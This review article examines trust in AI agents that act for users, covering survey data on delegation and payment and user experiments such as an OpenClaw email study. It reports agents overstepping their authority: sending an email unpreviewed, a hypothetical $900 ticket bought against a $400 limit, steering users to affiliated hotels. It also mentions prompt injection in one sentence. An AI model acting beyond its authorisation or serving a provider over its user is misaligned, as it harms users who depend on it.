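# Trust in AI agents that act on a user's behalf: ownership, permissions and liability

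## What an AI agent is and what trusting one involves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, such as sending an email, filling in a web form, buying something or running a command on a computer. Most current agents run on a large language model, as chatbots do. A chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, while an agent's output goes to other software, which carries it out. In a travel example from *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a chatbot drafts an itinerary on request, but an agent can also search the booking sites, compare prices with what it has stored about the user's tastes and budget, and pay with a saved card.

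With older software, the user had to carry out each step, such as opening a page or pressing a button. With an agent, Cheong, Hua and colleagues write in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, "the human specifies ends, and the system chooses means." In their example, a parent asks for a flight home that lands before a daughter's recital, and for the dentist's appointment to be moved if the two clash. The parent doesn't mention calendars, fare searches or messages to the dentist's office. Delegation means handing over a task in this way, with some discretion over how to do it.

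*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes an agent as working in a loop in which the system takes in its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, and observes the result, repeating until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. The user writes one instruction at the start, and the later steps depend on things the user has not seen, such as a fare that sold out a minute ago or a reply from a stranger. Those steps also affect other people's systems. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) includes this in its definition of an agent, whose actions "invoke other systems and change their state", so its errors spread into records and later decisions. A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only once a person acts on it.

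Where exactly the line falls is partly a matter of convenience. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents and needed a test for what to let in. They settled on four criteria:

- Autonomy: the system does most of a task by itself, though it may still turn to the user for critical decisions.
- Goal complexity: it can take a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions and reliably make at least three tool calls of its own.
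- Action on its environment: it can choose its tools and has write access to a computer, so that it does more than converse.
- Generality: it copes with vague instructions and with new tasks.

The cutoff of three tool calls divides a continuum, and a single product can fall on both sides of it. The same ChatGPT window can answer a question or operate a website, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside the chat. How often the system stops to ask the user is also a design choice, as Genasci Smith and colleagues stress, and the user doesn't always make that choice.

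By late 2026 agents were easy to get, but most people did not use them. Since early 2025 seven large companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had built their own agents into browsers and apps. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on the user's own computer, had more than 370,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, although a star is closer to a bookmark than to an installation. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) describes a survey of 7,675 people by the firm Channel V Media, which found that 8% of US adults use agentic AI. Delegating work to AI of any kind is more common. In *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026), 20% of 1,106 employed US adults said that AI now handled at least one task they used to pass to a coworker or contractor, but this figure includes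 people who use chatbots rather than agents.

### The parties around one agent

Using an AI agent usually involves more parties than a person and the agent. For example, HubSpot, which sells software for managing customer relations, offers a product called Breeze that lets a business build its own agents by filling in templates. A furniture wholesaler could use it to make an agent that keeps customer records up to date.

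| Party | Role | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gives the agent its task | A sales clerk at the wholesaler |
| Owner | Sets the agent up; the agent runs in its name | The wholesaler |
| Model trainer | Trains the language model | OpenAI |
| Host | Runs the trained model on servers and sets the terms of service | Whichever company runs OpenAI's model for HubSpot |
| Application developer | Builds the software around the model, with its tools and standing instructions | HubSpot |
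| Third party | Deals with the agent, or feels its effects, without being its user or provider | A customer whose record the agent changes |

The trainer, the host and the application developer are all providers, meaning companies that train, host or sell the agent. Other products divide the roles differently. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent and builds the software around it, and a private subscriber is both user and owner. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home is also both user and owner, and runs the agent program too. In the wholesaler's case there may be no user, because a Breeze agent can start by itself when a database entry changes, and the owner can let it work without anyone's approval.

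All these parties influence what the agent does. The trainer shapes the model, the developer writes standing instructions that the user never sees, and the owner decides which tools to connect. A third party can also influence the agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page or an email so that the agent follows the wrong person's instructions. None of them sees the whole system. HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use Breeze, and the wholesaler can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single body bears clear responsibility in such arrangements. They also found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied depend on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so a user who relies on several brands may be relying on the same model.

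Cheong and colleagues count the involvement of so many parties as one of three obstacles to applying the law of agency, which assumes that one agent acts for one principal. It also complicates the ordinary notion of trust, because if the clerk trusts "the agent", it is unclear whom or what she trusts.

### Trust as willingness to depend

Pochampally and colleagues borrow their definition of trust in AI agents from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party." Trust in this sense is willingness to depend on something one cannot fully check, so a user who reads every email before the agent sends it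 may trust the agent to draft emails but does not yet trust it to send them.

Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation and from predictability, and both distinctions matter for agents. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, someone may use an agent because her employer requires it, or because the card she gave it holds only $50. Usage figures are therefore a poor measure of trust and could overstate or understate it. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, but nobody brings her bad news. In the same way, a user may know that an agent will always pick the sponsored hotel and not trust it to choose well for her.

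This definition is hard to apply to AI agents because Mayer and colleagues meant it for a party that the truster perceives as acting with volition, and it is far from obvious that an AI agent has any. Staufer and colleagues say they use words like "pursue" and "choose" only as shorthand for computation. One reply is that the definition depends on what the truster perceives, and plenty of users talk to their agents as they would to a human assistant. Another is that users are really trusting the companies behind the agent, which seems right for some purposes and wrong for others. Whether a company will sell its users' data depends on what people in that company intend. But an agent may misread a date whatever anyone intends, and the user is just as exposed.

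### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reviewed the factors that earlier writers thought made a party worth trusting, up to ten in a single theory, and argued that three account for most of trustworthiness.

Ability is the set of skills that lets a party have influence in a particular domain. Mayer and colleagues illustrate the restriction to a domain with a technical expert whom a firm trusts with analysis but would never send to open talks with an important customer. For an agent, ability means finding the right file or the cheaper fare, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. The agent also has to succeed consistently. Cheong and colleagues cite an evaluation of 14 leading agents in which systems that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run.

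Mayer and colleagues define integrity as adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Consistency is not enough, since a party that always put its own profit first would be consistent. For agents, Pochampally and colleagues judge ability by the quality of the output and integrity by whether the agent stays within the limits of what the user authorised. When an agent sends an email, the user has to judge both whether the email was good and whether the agent should have sent it, since a well-written email can still go to the wrong person.

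Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes that the other party wants to do her good, apart from any profit motive. The model case is a mentor who helps a protégé without expecting a reward. Benevolence is the hardest of the three to apply to software, because it seems to require an attachment to the user, and a user has little reason to assume that an agent has one. The question that still applies is whose interests the agent is designed to serve when the user's and a provider's conflict. Genasci Smith and colleagues imagine an AI travel agent that books a room at an affiliated hotel and doesn't mention the cheaper, better-reviewed ones nearby. Such an agent might be very good at booking hotels and might have stayed within every limit the user set.

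In this sense the three can vary separately, as Mayer and colleagues argue. They also predict that people go by integrity early in a relationship, because they can learn about it from others and have little evidence of benevolence. Benevolence comes to count for more as the two parties deal with each other. With agents, this shift may never happen. A user who books twenty trips through an agent will learn a good deal about whether it gets dates right but almost nothing about whether it steers her, because she does not see the options it passed over.

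### Four questions in one

To ask people whether they trust an agent is to ask at least four things at once:

1. Will it do the task well?
2. Will it stay within its authority, that is, within what someone has allowed it to do in their name?
3. Whose interests does it serve?
4. Who makes good a loss?

The first three correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence. The fourth has no counterpart there and is not really about the agent, which has no money to pay anyone back. Whether the user recovers a loss depends on contracts, the refund rules of shops and card companies, and ultimately liability, the legal obligation to answer for a loss.

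It still belongs with the others, because it affects what people are prepared to delegate. In Mayer and colleagues' model, people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive before they act on it. A shop that takes back any wrong order lowers the risk, so a customer may let an agent order for her even if she trusts it no more than before. Someone who refuses to let an agent book a holiday might be thinking of any of the four. She may doubt that it can handle a connection in Frankfurt, or she may be sure that it can but suspect that it earns a commission. A more capable agent would address only the first of these worries.

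All four questions assume that someone has chosen to have the agent act. This makes them different from most worries about deepfakes (synthetic audio, images or video that pass for real people or events) and bots (automated accounts or programs that often pass for human).

These questions would arise if, for example, a user asked an agent to book a flight for at most $400 and the agent bought a non-refundable ticket for $900.

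## What people say in surveys about letting agents act

Few people have yet let an agent buy a plane ticket, so most of the evidence on whether they would comes from surveys. Most of these surveys deal with shopping and payment, and companies that sell payment, fraud-prevention or identity services paid for several of them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) is a broader, academic survey that covers 45 tasks, from writing a packing list to coping with stress.

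### Forty-five tasks in nine areas of life

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, recruited through the researchers' own contacts and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person saw one randomly chosen task from each of nine areas of life and answered the same questions about each task, so the results show how one person's willingness varies between areas such as travel and medicine. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Answers ranged from none (scored 0) to the entire amount (4).

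| Area | Average answer (0 to 4) | Two of its five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels; comparing commuting routes |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages; scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Making flashcards; debugging code |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes; adjusting the heating |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Cancelling unused subscriptions; tracking a budget |
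| Workplace | 1.96 | Preparing expense claims; reviewing job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Explaining symptoms; keeping track of medication |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Editing video; writing stories |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Keeping a journal; finding ways to cope with stress |

Eight of the nine averages are within half a point of each other, close to "a moderate amount". The exception is mental health, where 32% of respondents wanted AI to do nothing at all. Respondents also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. Personal finance is in the middle of the table, but it had the second-highest share of people who wanted AI to do none of the task (19%) and the third-highest share who wanted it to do everything (17%).

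The ranking also depends on which tasks represented each area. Communication ranks second, but three of its five tasks were drafting, translating and summarising, which a chatbot can do. None of the finance tasks involved buying anything. A respondent who would gladly have AI sort her bank statements might not let it spend her money, so the survey doesn't conflict with polls that find great reluctance about payment.

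Wheeler and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each factor predicted willingness to delegate, holding the others equal. Trust was the strongest predictor, and people who trusted the agent one point more, on a five-point scale, wanted it to do 0.47 points more of the task. People also wanted to delegate more if they wanted AI to take the lead (0.20 per point), had already used AI for the same task (0.16) or expected to save money (0.07 per point). Those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less. General attitude to AI made no reliable difference once the model included these factors, which fits the view of Mayer and colleagues that trust in someone's ability is specific to a domain.

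The result for trust is less informative than it looks, because asking how far respondents trusted an AI agent to complete the task is close to asking how much of the task they would hand over. The trust question is also mostly about the agent's ability, the first of the four questions that trust in an agent involves. Wheeler and colleagues did ask about interests, specifically whether people thought the agent would put the provider's business goals ahead of their own needs, but they left the answers out of the model.

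Most surprisingly, people who worried more about their personal data were about as willing to delegate as others, once the model had taken other factors into account. The estimated effect was 0.003 points, with a margin of about 0.04 either way. Privacy may still affect what people delegate, in ways this estimate leaves out. Concern was highest for mental health and personal finance and lowest for learning, but the model compares tasks only within an area, so the estimate excludes differences between areas. The model also holds trust constant. If a woman trusts an agent less because she fears it will leak her medical history, her reluctance counts as an effect of low trust, not of privacy concern. The finding is therefore only that, among people who trust an agent equally with similar tasks, the more worried ones are about as willing to delegate as the rest.

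Wheeler and colleagues also let people describe in their own words how they would like AI to do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 48% included a request for the system to carry out the task itself, 66% included a request for help or advice, and about a quarter included both. One respondent wanted an agent to find free appointment times but ask before confirming one. Wheeler and colleagues call this preference "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the important decisions.

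People may well want that, but the answers support it only modestly. Only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override what the AI did. Many of the tasks, such as recommending a film, leave little to approve, and some people may have taken approval for granted. Still, the figure is far lower than in polls that ask about approval directly.

The respondents were also unusually keen on AI. About 62% viewed it positively, and more than half used a language model at least daily. The general public would probably give lower scores, though perhaps in a similar order. Even these respondents trusted a human worker, or a human and an AI together, more than an AI agent alone. The median amount they would pay for a single use was only $10, and only $5 for travel, the area they most wanted to hand over.

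### Polls on use, payment and approval

Other polls have larger samples and ask more directly about agents that act or pay. The largest is *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) by EY, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI. Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* reports a survey commissioned by Sumsub, which sells identity checks. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a poll published by SEON, which sells fraud prevention. Visa (2026) hired the Harris Poll to run a survey that asked about Visa's own brand, among others. *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* comes from Forrester, a research firm that sells its findings to companies. It dates its survey only to "April", but the year is almost certainly 2026, because the analyst Lily Varon (2026) presented the research in a webinar of the same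 title that June.

| Poll | People surveyed | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 18,152 adults in 23 markets, 2026 | Use, in the past six months, of AI that acts without human intervention | 16% had used it |
| Blackbox, for Sumsub | 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan; date not stated | Human approval before an agent acts | 77% prefer it |
| SEON, in Bacudo | 2,026 US adults, published November 2026 | An agent using the person's card details for a purchase the person requested | 50% uncomfortable |
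| Visa | 2,065 US adults, May 26–28, 2026 | Trust in generative AI, or in Visa, to handle payments by AI | 23% trust generative AI, 61% trust Visa |
| Forrester | Online adults in the US, UK and Canada, April 2026 | An agent completing a purchase and paying by itself, even within limits set in advance | About 75% uncomfortable |

EY's 16% is the only figure in the table for things people say they have already done. Ten percent said they had used agents to buy products, 11% had let AI refill a shopping cart and pay, and 11% had let it handle banking tasks without stepping in. Nine percent said they had used a self-driving vehicle, which suggests that EY's "autonomous AI" covers more than AI agents. EY weights every market equally, so Norway counts as much as India, and the 16% is an average across markets, not a share of the world's population. The figure was 24% in the markets EY calls "Pioneer"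 and 11% in the "Lagging" ones. That gap partly reflects how EY sorted the markets, because it used the share of autonomous users to decide which were pioneers.

SEON's poll found much higher use, with 68% of US adults saying they used an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task. This can't be right if "agent" means a system that takes actions with tools. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that only 72% of US adults had ever used a major AI tool, so nearly all of them would have to be using agents every week. It's much more likely that SEON's respondents counted chatbots. The 8% in the Channel V Media survey is a better guide to how rare agents still are, though it also depends on people knowing which of their tools are agents.

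The polls agree much more closely on where willingness drops, which is at the point of payment. When YouGov polled 1,287 US adults in December 2025, 66% of baby boomers trusted AI to compare prices but only 12% trusted it to place an order. Gen Z trusted AI less to compare prices (51%) but more to place an order (about 20%). The fraud-prevention company Riskified surveyed 2,000 people in the US and the UK in early 2026. According to Digital Transactions' *Many Consumers Say ‘No Thanks’ to Agent-Based Payments* (2026), 61.5% had used AI to find products and 55% were not comfortable with an agent buying for them. Forrester found that some people would even let an agent fill the shopping cart by itself, as long as it left the payment, which may be harder to undo, to them.

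EY asked respondents to choose between an AI that acts alone, an AI that assists, and no AI at all. 36% preferred AI to apply discounts at the checkout by itself, but only 19% wanted it to shop for household items alone and 14% wanted it to make investment decisions alone. In each case, the largest group chose an AI that assists. A yes-or-no poll would have forced this group into one of those two answers.

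Blackbox's respondents wanted similar limits. Of those surveyed, 47% wanted to approve every financial transaction themselves, and 44% would let an agent take only limited actions in apps they had picked. Only about one in ten were fully comfortable with an agent acting independently, including on financial decisions.

People disagree more about who should answer for a loss. In SEON's poll, 65% of those with an opinion said that the company behind the agent should take responsibility for a fraudulent transaction the agent had completed, and 14% said that they themselves should. Blackbox asked about a financial mistake instead, and 28% named the company that built the AI, 20% the user and 14% the platform where the transaction took place, while 38% wanted all parties to share responsibility. SEON's published answers include no shared option, but this explains only part of the gap, because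 the company's figure in Blackbox's survey rises only to 45% when those who chose shared responsibility are excluded. The kind of loss may also matter, since fraud suggests that someone's security failed, while a mistake could come from a vague instruction.

### What people choose when limits have a cost

Most polls ask people whether they want a safeguard without mentioning its drawbacks. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that seeks public input on AI, mentioned a drawback when it surveyed just over a thousand people from several regions for *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. The survey covered agents that handle money, suggest medical actions or organise family logistics. Around eight in ten people preferred an agent that asks permission first, even if it works more slowly. Three-quarters thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes by AI were very important.

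This is better evidence for approval than Blackbox's 77%, because the respondents had been told that the agent would be slower, but they hadn't experienced the delay. The sample is also limited, and the Collective Intelligence Project describes a later round of the same series as "not a nationally representative opinion poll".

In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a "deliberative poll" of 503 people from the United States and India, which it describes in *People Shaping AI*. Participants received briefing materials that outside academics and nonprofits had checked for balance, discussed them in small groups and put questions to experts. The method is meant to show what people would think if they knew more about the subject, which is useful for a technology that most of them have never used.

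The participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion they became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural preferences instead of inferring them from location or language.

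This openness may be consistent with Forrester's result, in which three-quarters stayed uncomfortable even with spending limits. People who reject agents that work within preset rules may accept agents that stop and ask for final approval. A $400 limit would have stopped the agent that bought a $900 ticket, but not one that bought a $380 ticket for the wrong day. A user who saw the booking first might have caught that mistake.

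It is harder to say how many people changed their minds at Stanford's forum, because both the lab's announcement and Meta's summary give the direction of opinion without percentages. Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and three other companies were partners in the project, and they have an interest in hearing that safeguards can win people over. The forum shows what might persuade people who are paying attention, but its participants spent hours discussing agents with experts, and most customers will use agents without any briefing.

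### Why the figures differ

Small changes in a survey question can change the results substantially. PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, published two articles on AI shopping agents within a year of each other. *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* (2026) draws on a report that tracked people's interest in AI agents. *AI Has Won the Shopping Trip. Not the Wallet* (2026) draws on later research, in which 14% said they would trust an AI app to hold their payment card. The findings are compatible because people can be interested in a shopping agent without being willing to give it their card.

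SEON's poll shows a similar contrast. Only half of the respondents said they were uncomfortable with an agent using their card for a purchase they had requested, yet just 15% would share financial information with an agent. Card details are financial information, so some people apparently accept this specific use of them even though they wouldn't share such information in general. The word "requested" probably also helps, because it implies that the user has already decided what to buy. Forrester asked about an agent that completes the purchase and pays autonomously, and more of its respondents were uncomfortable.

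People who don't say they are uncomfortable with an agent don't necessarily trust it. They include people with no strong feelings, many of whom would not say they trust an agent either. This may partly explain why half of Americans in SEON's poll did not say they were uncomfortable, while only 23% in Visa's poll said they trust generative AI with payments.

The Harris poll compares trust in a technology (23%) with trust in Visa (61%), a card company that people have known for decades, so it doesn't show that Visa's involvement raises trust in an agent. Harris also asked about each brand in only about half of the sample, so the two figures need not come from the same people. *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (Forestell, 2026), by Visa's chief product and strategy officer, nevertheless describes trust as jumping from 23% to 61% "when Visa is the one securing the transaction".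 Testing that claim would require describing the same agent to two random groups and mentioning Visa to only one of them.

The result is still somewhat plausible, because a person who trusts Visa with a payment may be thinking about who will refund her if it goes wrong rather than whether the AI will pick the right couch. But other polls give less reason to think that a familiar name is enough to earn trust. Forrester found that trust was low whichever company the shopping agent came from. In Riskified's survey, as Russell reports for the trade publication Chain Store Age, 46.5% of respondents did not trust any company to manage purchases for them.

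The sponsors emphasise results that suit their interests. Visa highlights people's trust in Visa. Blackbox's survey for Sumsub, which sells identity checks, found that 78% of respondents would trust agents more if the agents had a "Verified AI Agent" feature. SEON's chief executive used his company's poll to recommend its tool for telling helpful agents from harmful ones. The numbers may still be accurate, because a sponsor can honestly get a welcome answer by choosing what to ask and which results to put first.

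Consumer Reports, a consumer group with no payment or fraud tools to sell, also found that people are reluctant to let agents handle money. For its *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026), it asked Americans about five possible uses of agentic AI in finance, and between 56% and 74% were at least somewhat uncomfortable with each. The evidence for particular safeguards is weaker, because people asked about only one have little reason to reject it. SEON's respondents could choose from several, and 39% chose strong identity verification, half the share that welcomed it in Blackbox's survey. More of them wanted human support if something went wrong (50%) or a way to reverse mistakes (42%), and 23% said that nothing would increase their trust. Although the two surveys took place in different countries, the difference in support for identity verification is large.

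### From answers to behaviour

EY's survey figures don't establish its conclusion that people say they don't trust AI but use it anyway in their everyday lives. If 16% of people let AI act for them and a majority have serious worries about it, the 16% could be the people who worry least. To show a gap between attitude and behaviour, EY would have to report how much users trust the agents they use, and even then, using an agent doesn't necessarily mean trusting it.

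Answers about the future are even harder to interpret because, as Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge, preferences may change once people have seen a real agent succeed or fail. Someone who refuses to let an agent pay may agree after twenty correct shopping lists, and someone who is relaxed about it may change her mind after the first wrong charge. Forrester offers a reason not to expect a quick shift. More than a decade after Apple Pay launched in the US, only one in four online adults there had used it for a purchase in the previous three months.

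Blackbox asked people to imagine that an agent had booked a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. Only 14% said they would stop using the agent. More than half (55%) would keep it for tasks that don't involve money, and 31% would go on using it for everything and treat the mistake as their own. Blackbox concludes that a mistake weakens trust but does not destroy it. That may be right, but the respondents had not lost any money. If they had, they might be less forgiving and less willing to blame themselves.

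Surveys can show that people want to approve each action an agent takes, but not whether they will read what they are asked to approve. A user who insists on checking every payment may look closely at the first few and approve later ones without reading them. Only records of use can show whether this happens.

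## What users do and feel in experiments with working agents

Experiments are closer to real use than surveys because participants react to something an agent has just done. But many experiments are small, rely on students and don't put participants' own money or reputation at risk.

### Five tasks with OpenClaw

Pochampally and colleagues tested whether trust in one agent changes from task to task. They chose 20 computer science undergraduates from 64 Virginia Tech students who had answered a screening survey. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. Each student gave OpenClaw the same five tasks in the same order, in a session of about 45 minutes. The agent worked with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the student answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average answers to three of them: how well the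 agent had done, how much the student trusted it, and how much the student wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
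| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Pick the final version of an assignment and check that nothing is missing | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted the agent fairly well on four of the tasks and only mildly wanted to approve its actions. They trusted it least on the email, where they wanted to approve its actions far more than on any other task. High stakes can't explain this, because they wanted approval least on the file check, where an error could mean handing in the wrong version of a graded assignment.

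The students' wish to check the result by hand hardly varied, with averages between 3.15 and 3.80. They were about as inclined to double-check a schedule as an email, but they were more likely to want the agent to ask first with the email. This makes sense because checking an email after it has been sent is of little use.

### Regret about an email that was good enough

The version of OpenClaw in the study sent the email without showing it to the student. In written comments, all 20 students objected to this, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret: a user's regret that an agent acted without authorisation, even though the result was good. They distinguish it from the loss of trust that follows an error, and from "automation surprise", the confusion a pilot feels when the autopilot does something correct that he doesn't understand.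 A user with delegation regret understands what the agent did and thinks it did the job competently, but wishes it had asked first.

One student's case fits this definition awkwardly. The student had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a person to review it, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." Read literally, the instruction gave the agent all the authority it needed, but the student had given it before there was an email to look at. Someone who tells a human assistant to "write to the landlord and send it" may likewise expect to see the draft if it turns out to mention a lawyer. So users can feel delegation regret even when the agent breaks no rule they have set, because some users find out what they are willing to authorise only when they see the particular action. If that is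 right, even a carefully worded permission given in advance won't prevent every case.

A milder case came up in the scheduling task, where OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file without mentioning it. Eight of the 20 students were surprised to find the file, though it was harmless and easy to delete. One student complained only that the agent hadn't mentioned it, so a one-line notice would probably have been enough.

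The claim that the students regretted a *good* result needs qualification. They gave the email the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so part of the drop in trust may reflect weaker work. The researchers also didn't measure regret directly, but inferred it from answers to a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invites complaints. Still, all 20 students made the same complaint when they were free to complain about anything.

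Despite their regret, most of the 20 participants agreed at the end that they would use OpenClaw in future with the right safeguards. Eighteen rated it as riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but 14 also rated it as more capable. The safeguard they asked for most often was a better preview before the agent acts (15 of 20).

### Does irreversibility explain it?

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the students reacted as they did because the action was both irreversible and visible to someone else. Irreversibility alone probably doesn't explain the reaction, because the researchers also classified the file check as irreversible, and the students reacted to it in the opposite way. That classification doesn't account for who takes the last step. OpenClaw sent the email itself, but in the file check it only named a file, which the student could inspect before submitting.

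The email task was also unusual in other ways. It involved a professor, whose opinion matters to a student. It always came second, straight after a harmless file search, so it was the first time the students saw the agent do anything that reached another person. Most importantly, the agent sent the email in the student's name without asking or showing them the draft. The students rated their wish for approval just afterwards, and their ratings might have been quite different if they had seen the draft first. Pochampally and colleagues concede that their design can't separate these causes and that the result is partly a reaction to one version of one agent. They also expect less technical users to be more cautious than computing students, which is plausible but can't be shown by a study of 20 computing students.

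An earlier study of agents that operate websites, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), also suggests that irreversibility only partly explains when users want control. Participants who were happy to let an agent search and type objected to letting it make payments because they feared it would overspend, which fits the irreversibility explanation. But participants were also frustrated when OpenAI's agent Operator chose among several acceptable options without consulting them, even though it asked before placing an order and a user can usually change such a choice before paying. They seem to have felt that the choice was theirs to make.

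To find the cause, researchers would need a factorial experiment, which varies each suspected cause independently so that every combination occurs. Pochampally and colleagues call for one that varies reversibility and visibility to others while holding the stakes constant. It might use these four actions:

| | The user can undo it | The user cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user sees it | The agent replaces a file and keeps the old copy | The agent replaces a file and erases the old copy |
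| Someone else sees it | The agent books a meeting with a professor that the user can cancel | The agent books a meeting that the user cannot cancel |

Any mistake would cost the participant the same amount, say $5 of their participation fee. The researchers would prepare the agent's work beforehand so that its quality did not vary, and each participant would see all four actions in random order. Half the participants would have an agent that shows each action before taking it, and the other half would have an agent that acts without showing them first.

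If irreversibility is the cause, people should want approval more for both actions in the right-hand column. If visibility is the cause, they should want it more for both meetings. If both are needed, they should want it more only for the meeting that the user cannot cancel. If the students were mainly reacting to an agent that hadn't asked, the differences should shrink in the group whose agent asks.

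The researchers would have to define "undo" carefully. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, experimented with files, databases and web browsers and found that recovery depends on what the system saved beforehand, what has changed since and which recovery method the user chooses. Users may also be wrong about whether they can get a file back, and whether they want to be asked for approval presumably depends on what they believe. The experiment would also need far more than 20 people. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, calculated that they needed 244 participants to detect moderate effects in a design with four separate groups.

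### Who hands over risky work

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) expected people to be reluctant to let an agent do things they can't undo, and so to do such tasks themselves when given the choice. They had 73 undergraduates carry out 16 small tasks on a website for managing posts and user accounts. One group had only the ordinary pages, a second could also ask an AI assistant to make the changes, and a third had instructions to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

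The students used the assistant about as much for deletions as for other tasks. They exchanged an average of 0.39 messages with it per deletion, 0.39 per lookup, 0.35 when creating something and 0.25 per update, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Use varied much more between people than between tasks. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation, and some students hardly used the assistant even when told to rely on it.

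This only slightly weakens the case that irreversibility matters. The students were working on a site built for the experiment, so a wrong deletion probably did them no harm. Counting messages is also a crude measure, since one unclear request can take several, and Dizon and colleagues call their result on risk inconclusive. More importantly, a person may be glad to have an agent delete a post and still want to see which post it is about to delete. Dizon and colleagues recorded whether students delegated the work, while Pochampally and colleagues asked whether the agent should pause. The two findings are compatible if people delegate risky actions about as readily as safe ones but want to be consulted before the risky ones happen.

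The large differences between people may be compatible with the claim of Pochampally and colleagues that trust depends on the task. The OpenClaw students' answers on approval also varied widely for every task except the email, where nearly everyone wanted the agent to ask. Personal habit may decide how people delegate ordinary work, while a few actions make almost everyone cautious.

Dizon and colleagues also found that the assistant saved students effort but not time. Those told to rely on it clicked about six times per task, compared with ten for those without it, but both groups took a little under 50 seconds.

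### Plausible plans and missed mistakes

Asking users to approve an agent's actions prevents mistakes only if the users notice them. He et al. tested how well 248 participants did this with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, now an old model. The agent wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both and some neither. Everyone went through the same six tasks, three with correct plans and three with faulty ones.

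Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. He and colleagues counted an answer as calibrated if the person trusted a correct plan or distrusted a faulty one. Depending on the task and the group, 75% to 97% of answers were calibrated for correct plans, but only 3% to 27% for faulty ones. Participants therefore trusted most plans, including the faulty ones. Being able to edit the plans did not improve their judgement, and on one task it made it slightly worse.

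One of the faulty plans shows why. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out. The plan reads well in English, and participants had to remember a rule from the tutorial to see the problem. The agent never completed the task correctly without editing, but succeeded 10% to 13% of the time when participants could edit the plan.

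However, the contrast between correct and faulty plans makes people look more gullible than they were. He and colleagues classed the plan for paying off a credit card as faulty, but the agent still completed that task correctly in 78% of cases without any help. People who trusted the plan were therefore usually right about the outcome, but the researchers' measure counted this trust as misplaced. Conversely, they classed the plan for a trip to Japan as correct, but the agent usually went on to pick an itinerary that broke the user's conditions. A separate question about trust in the execution is more informative, because the researchers compared those answers with what happened. About 65% of the answers matched the outcome, and the figure was almost the same in all four groups, so involving people didn't improve their judgment.

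User involvement had mixed effects on the results. Checking each step raised success on the Japan trip from about 5% to more than 20%, because some participants noticed the wrong itinerary. On a simple alarm-setting task, where the original plan was correct, letting people edit that plan lowered success from 95% to 75% when the agent then ran on its own. Involvement also took more mental effort and left people less confident.

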